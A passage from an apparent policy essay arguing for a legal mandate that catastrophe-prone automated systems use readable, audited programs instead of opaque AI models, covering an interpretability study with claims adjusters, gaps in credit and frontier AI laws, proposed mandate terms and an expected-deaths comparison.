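| Sentences read in context, approved concepts | 66.3% | 81.4% | 19.8% |

Requiring approved concepts lowered performance by only two or three points when the way the model read sentences stayed the same. Most of the overall loss came from having the model read each sentence alone, which Kenny and Shah preferred because it then recognised the concepts much better. Even so, it ranked the right concept first less than half the time. A regulator could confirm that the model used only permitted concepts but couldn't be sure it had applied them correctly to a given accident. Part of the problem is that the concepts are vague, as the two teams of workers agreed on only 61% of them, even by a lenient measure. The network that compares the sentences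 also remains opaque.

The researchers then asked eight professional claims adjusters to judge eight statements each, half of them with the model's help. They averaged 110 seconds per statement with help and 123 without it. Five adjusters were faster with help and three were slower. The paper reports a statistically significant difference between these two groups, but the researchers had grouped people by whether they got faster, so the test is little evidence of whether the model helps. The study also didn't compare the model with a black box, so any benefit may have come from the predictions rather than the highlighted sentences.

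### From refused loans to catastrophes

The laws on credit and personal data rely on people noticing mistakes and complaining. If a credit model receives a million applications a year and wrongly refuses one in 100, 10,000 people get a mistaken refusal letter, and a court or regulator has a good chance of seeing a pattern. But if a power-grid controller has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a national disaster, there will probably be nothing to complain about for centuries, and the first complaint would come after the disaster.

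Most of these laws also apply only when an organisation makes a decision about a person, so they don't cover a model that improves training code inside an AI company. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, and the security incidents of 2026 occurred at that stage.

Competition across borders is less of a problem for these laws than it would be for rules on frontier AI. A foreign lender has to follow American law to lend to Americans, so being based abroad gives it no advantage in that market. A country could likewise protect its own power grid by requiring readable controllers, whatever other countries do, but this requirement would not stop someone abroad from using a frontier model to attack the grid.

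Aviation regulation is a better precedent because it deals with rare, severe harm and requires approval in advance. Countries also recognise one another's certificates under an international treaty, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to comply. But aircraft software performs well-defined tasks, and airlines can wait years for a new version, while a company defending its network against attackers often needs one in less than a week.

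Newer laws deal with frontier developers directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents, and send state officials summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits. In the EU, the AI Office can now order some companies to provide access to their systems and explain them, and can appoint outside auditors. Unlike the White House accord, these laws are binding. They address some of the internal risks that explanation laws don't cover, but none of them requires anyone to replace a model with a readable program.

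### Terms for a mandate

A law requiring transparent artifacts could combine aviation's advance approval with the audits in the newer laws. It would need at least these terms:

1. **Scope.** The law covers any automated system whose failure or misuse could plausibly cause a catastrophe. California's definition is a usable threshold: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
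2. **Run time.** The system may not call a frontier model while in use. It may contain smaller opaque parts only if readable code limits what they can do.
3. **Readability.** Engineers who did not build the artifact must predict its behaviour and find deliberately planted faults within a fixed time. A developer's own claim that its code is readable does not count.
4. **Specification.** People write or approve the specification, without relying on the generator to explain it. Approval depends on a proof where one is feasible, and on independent tests elsewhere.
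5. **Internal use.** Running the generator counts as deployment, even if no customer has access to it. The developer must isolate it, keep records of its work and have people approve each revision before installation.
6. **Auditors.** Outside auditors can see the code, the records and any legal advice about the system, and can publish what they find. Misleading them is an offence, since officials misled the Ombudsman who examined Robodebt.
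7. **Existing systems.** Black boxes already in use must comply by a fixed date, so that nobody gains by installing one just before the law takes effect.
8. **Exemptions.** An operator can keep a black box if it shows that no available artifact does the job acceptably. The exemption expires after two years, because generators improve.

The exemptions would probably cause the most argument. Suppose a readable controller for a country's water supply makes mistakes that kill 12 people a year, and an opaque one makes fewer, killing ten. Suppose the opaque controller also has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a failure that kills 10,000, while the readable one has no such risk. The expected number of deaths from the opaque controller is then

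10 + 10,000/1,000 = 20

a year, so the mandate would save eight lives a year on average. But if the chance of the large failure is really one in 10,000, the total is only 11, and the mandate would cost a life each year. Regulators could count the two extra deaths from the readable controller, but they would have to estimate the chance of a failure that had never happened.
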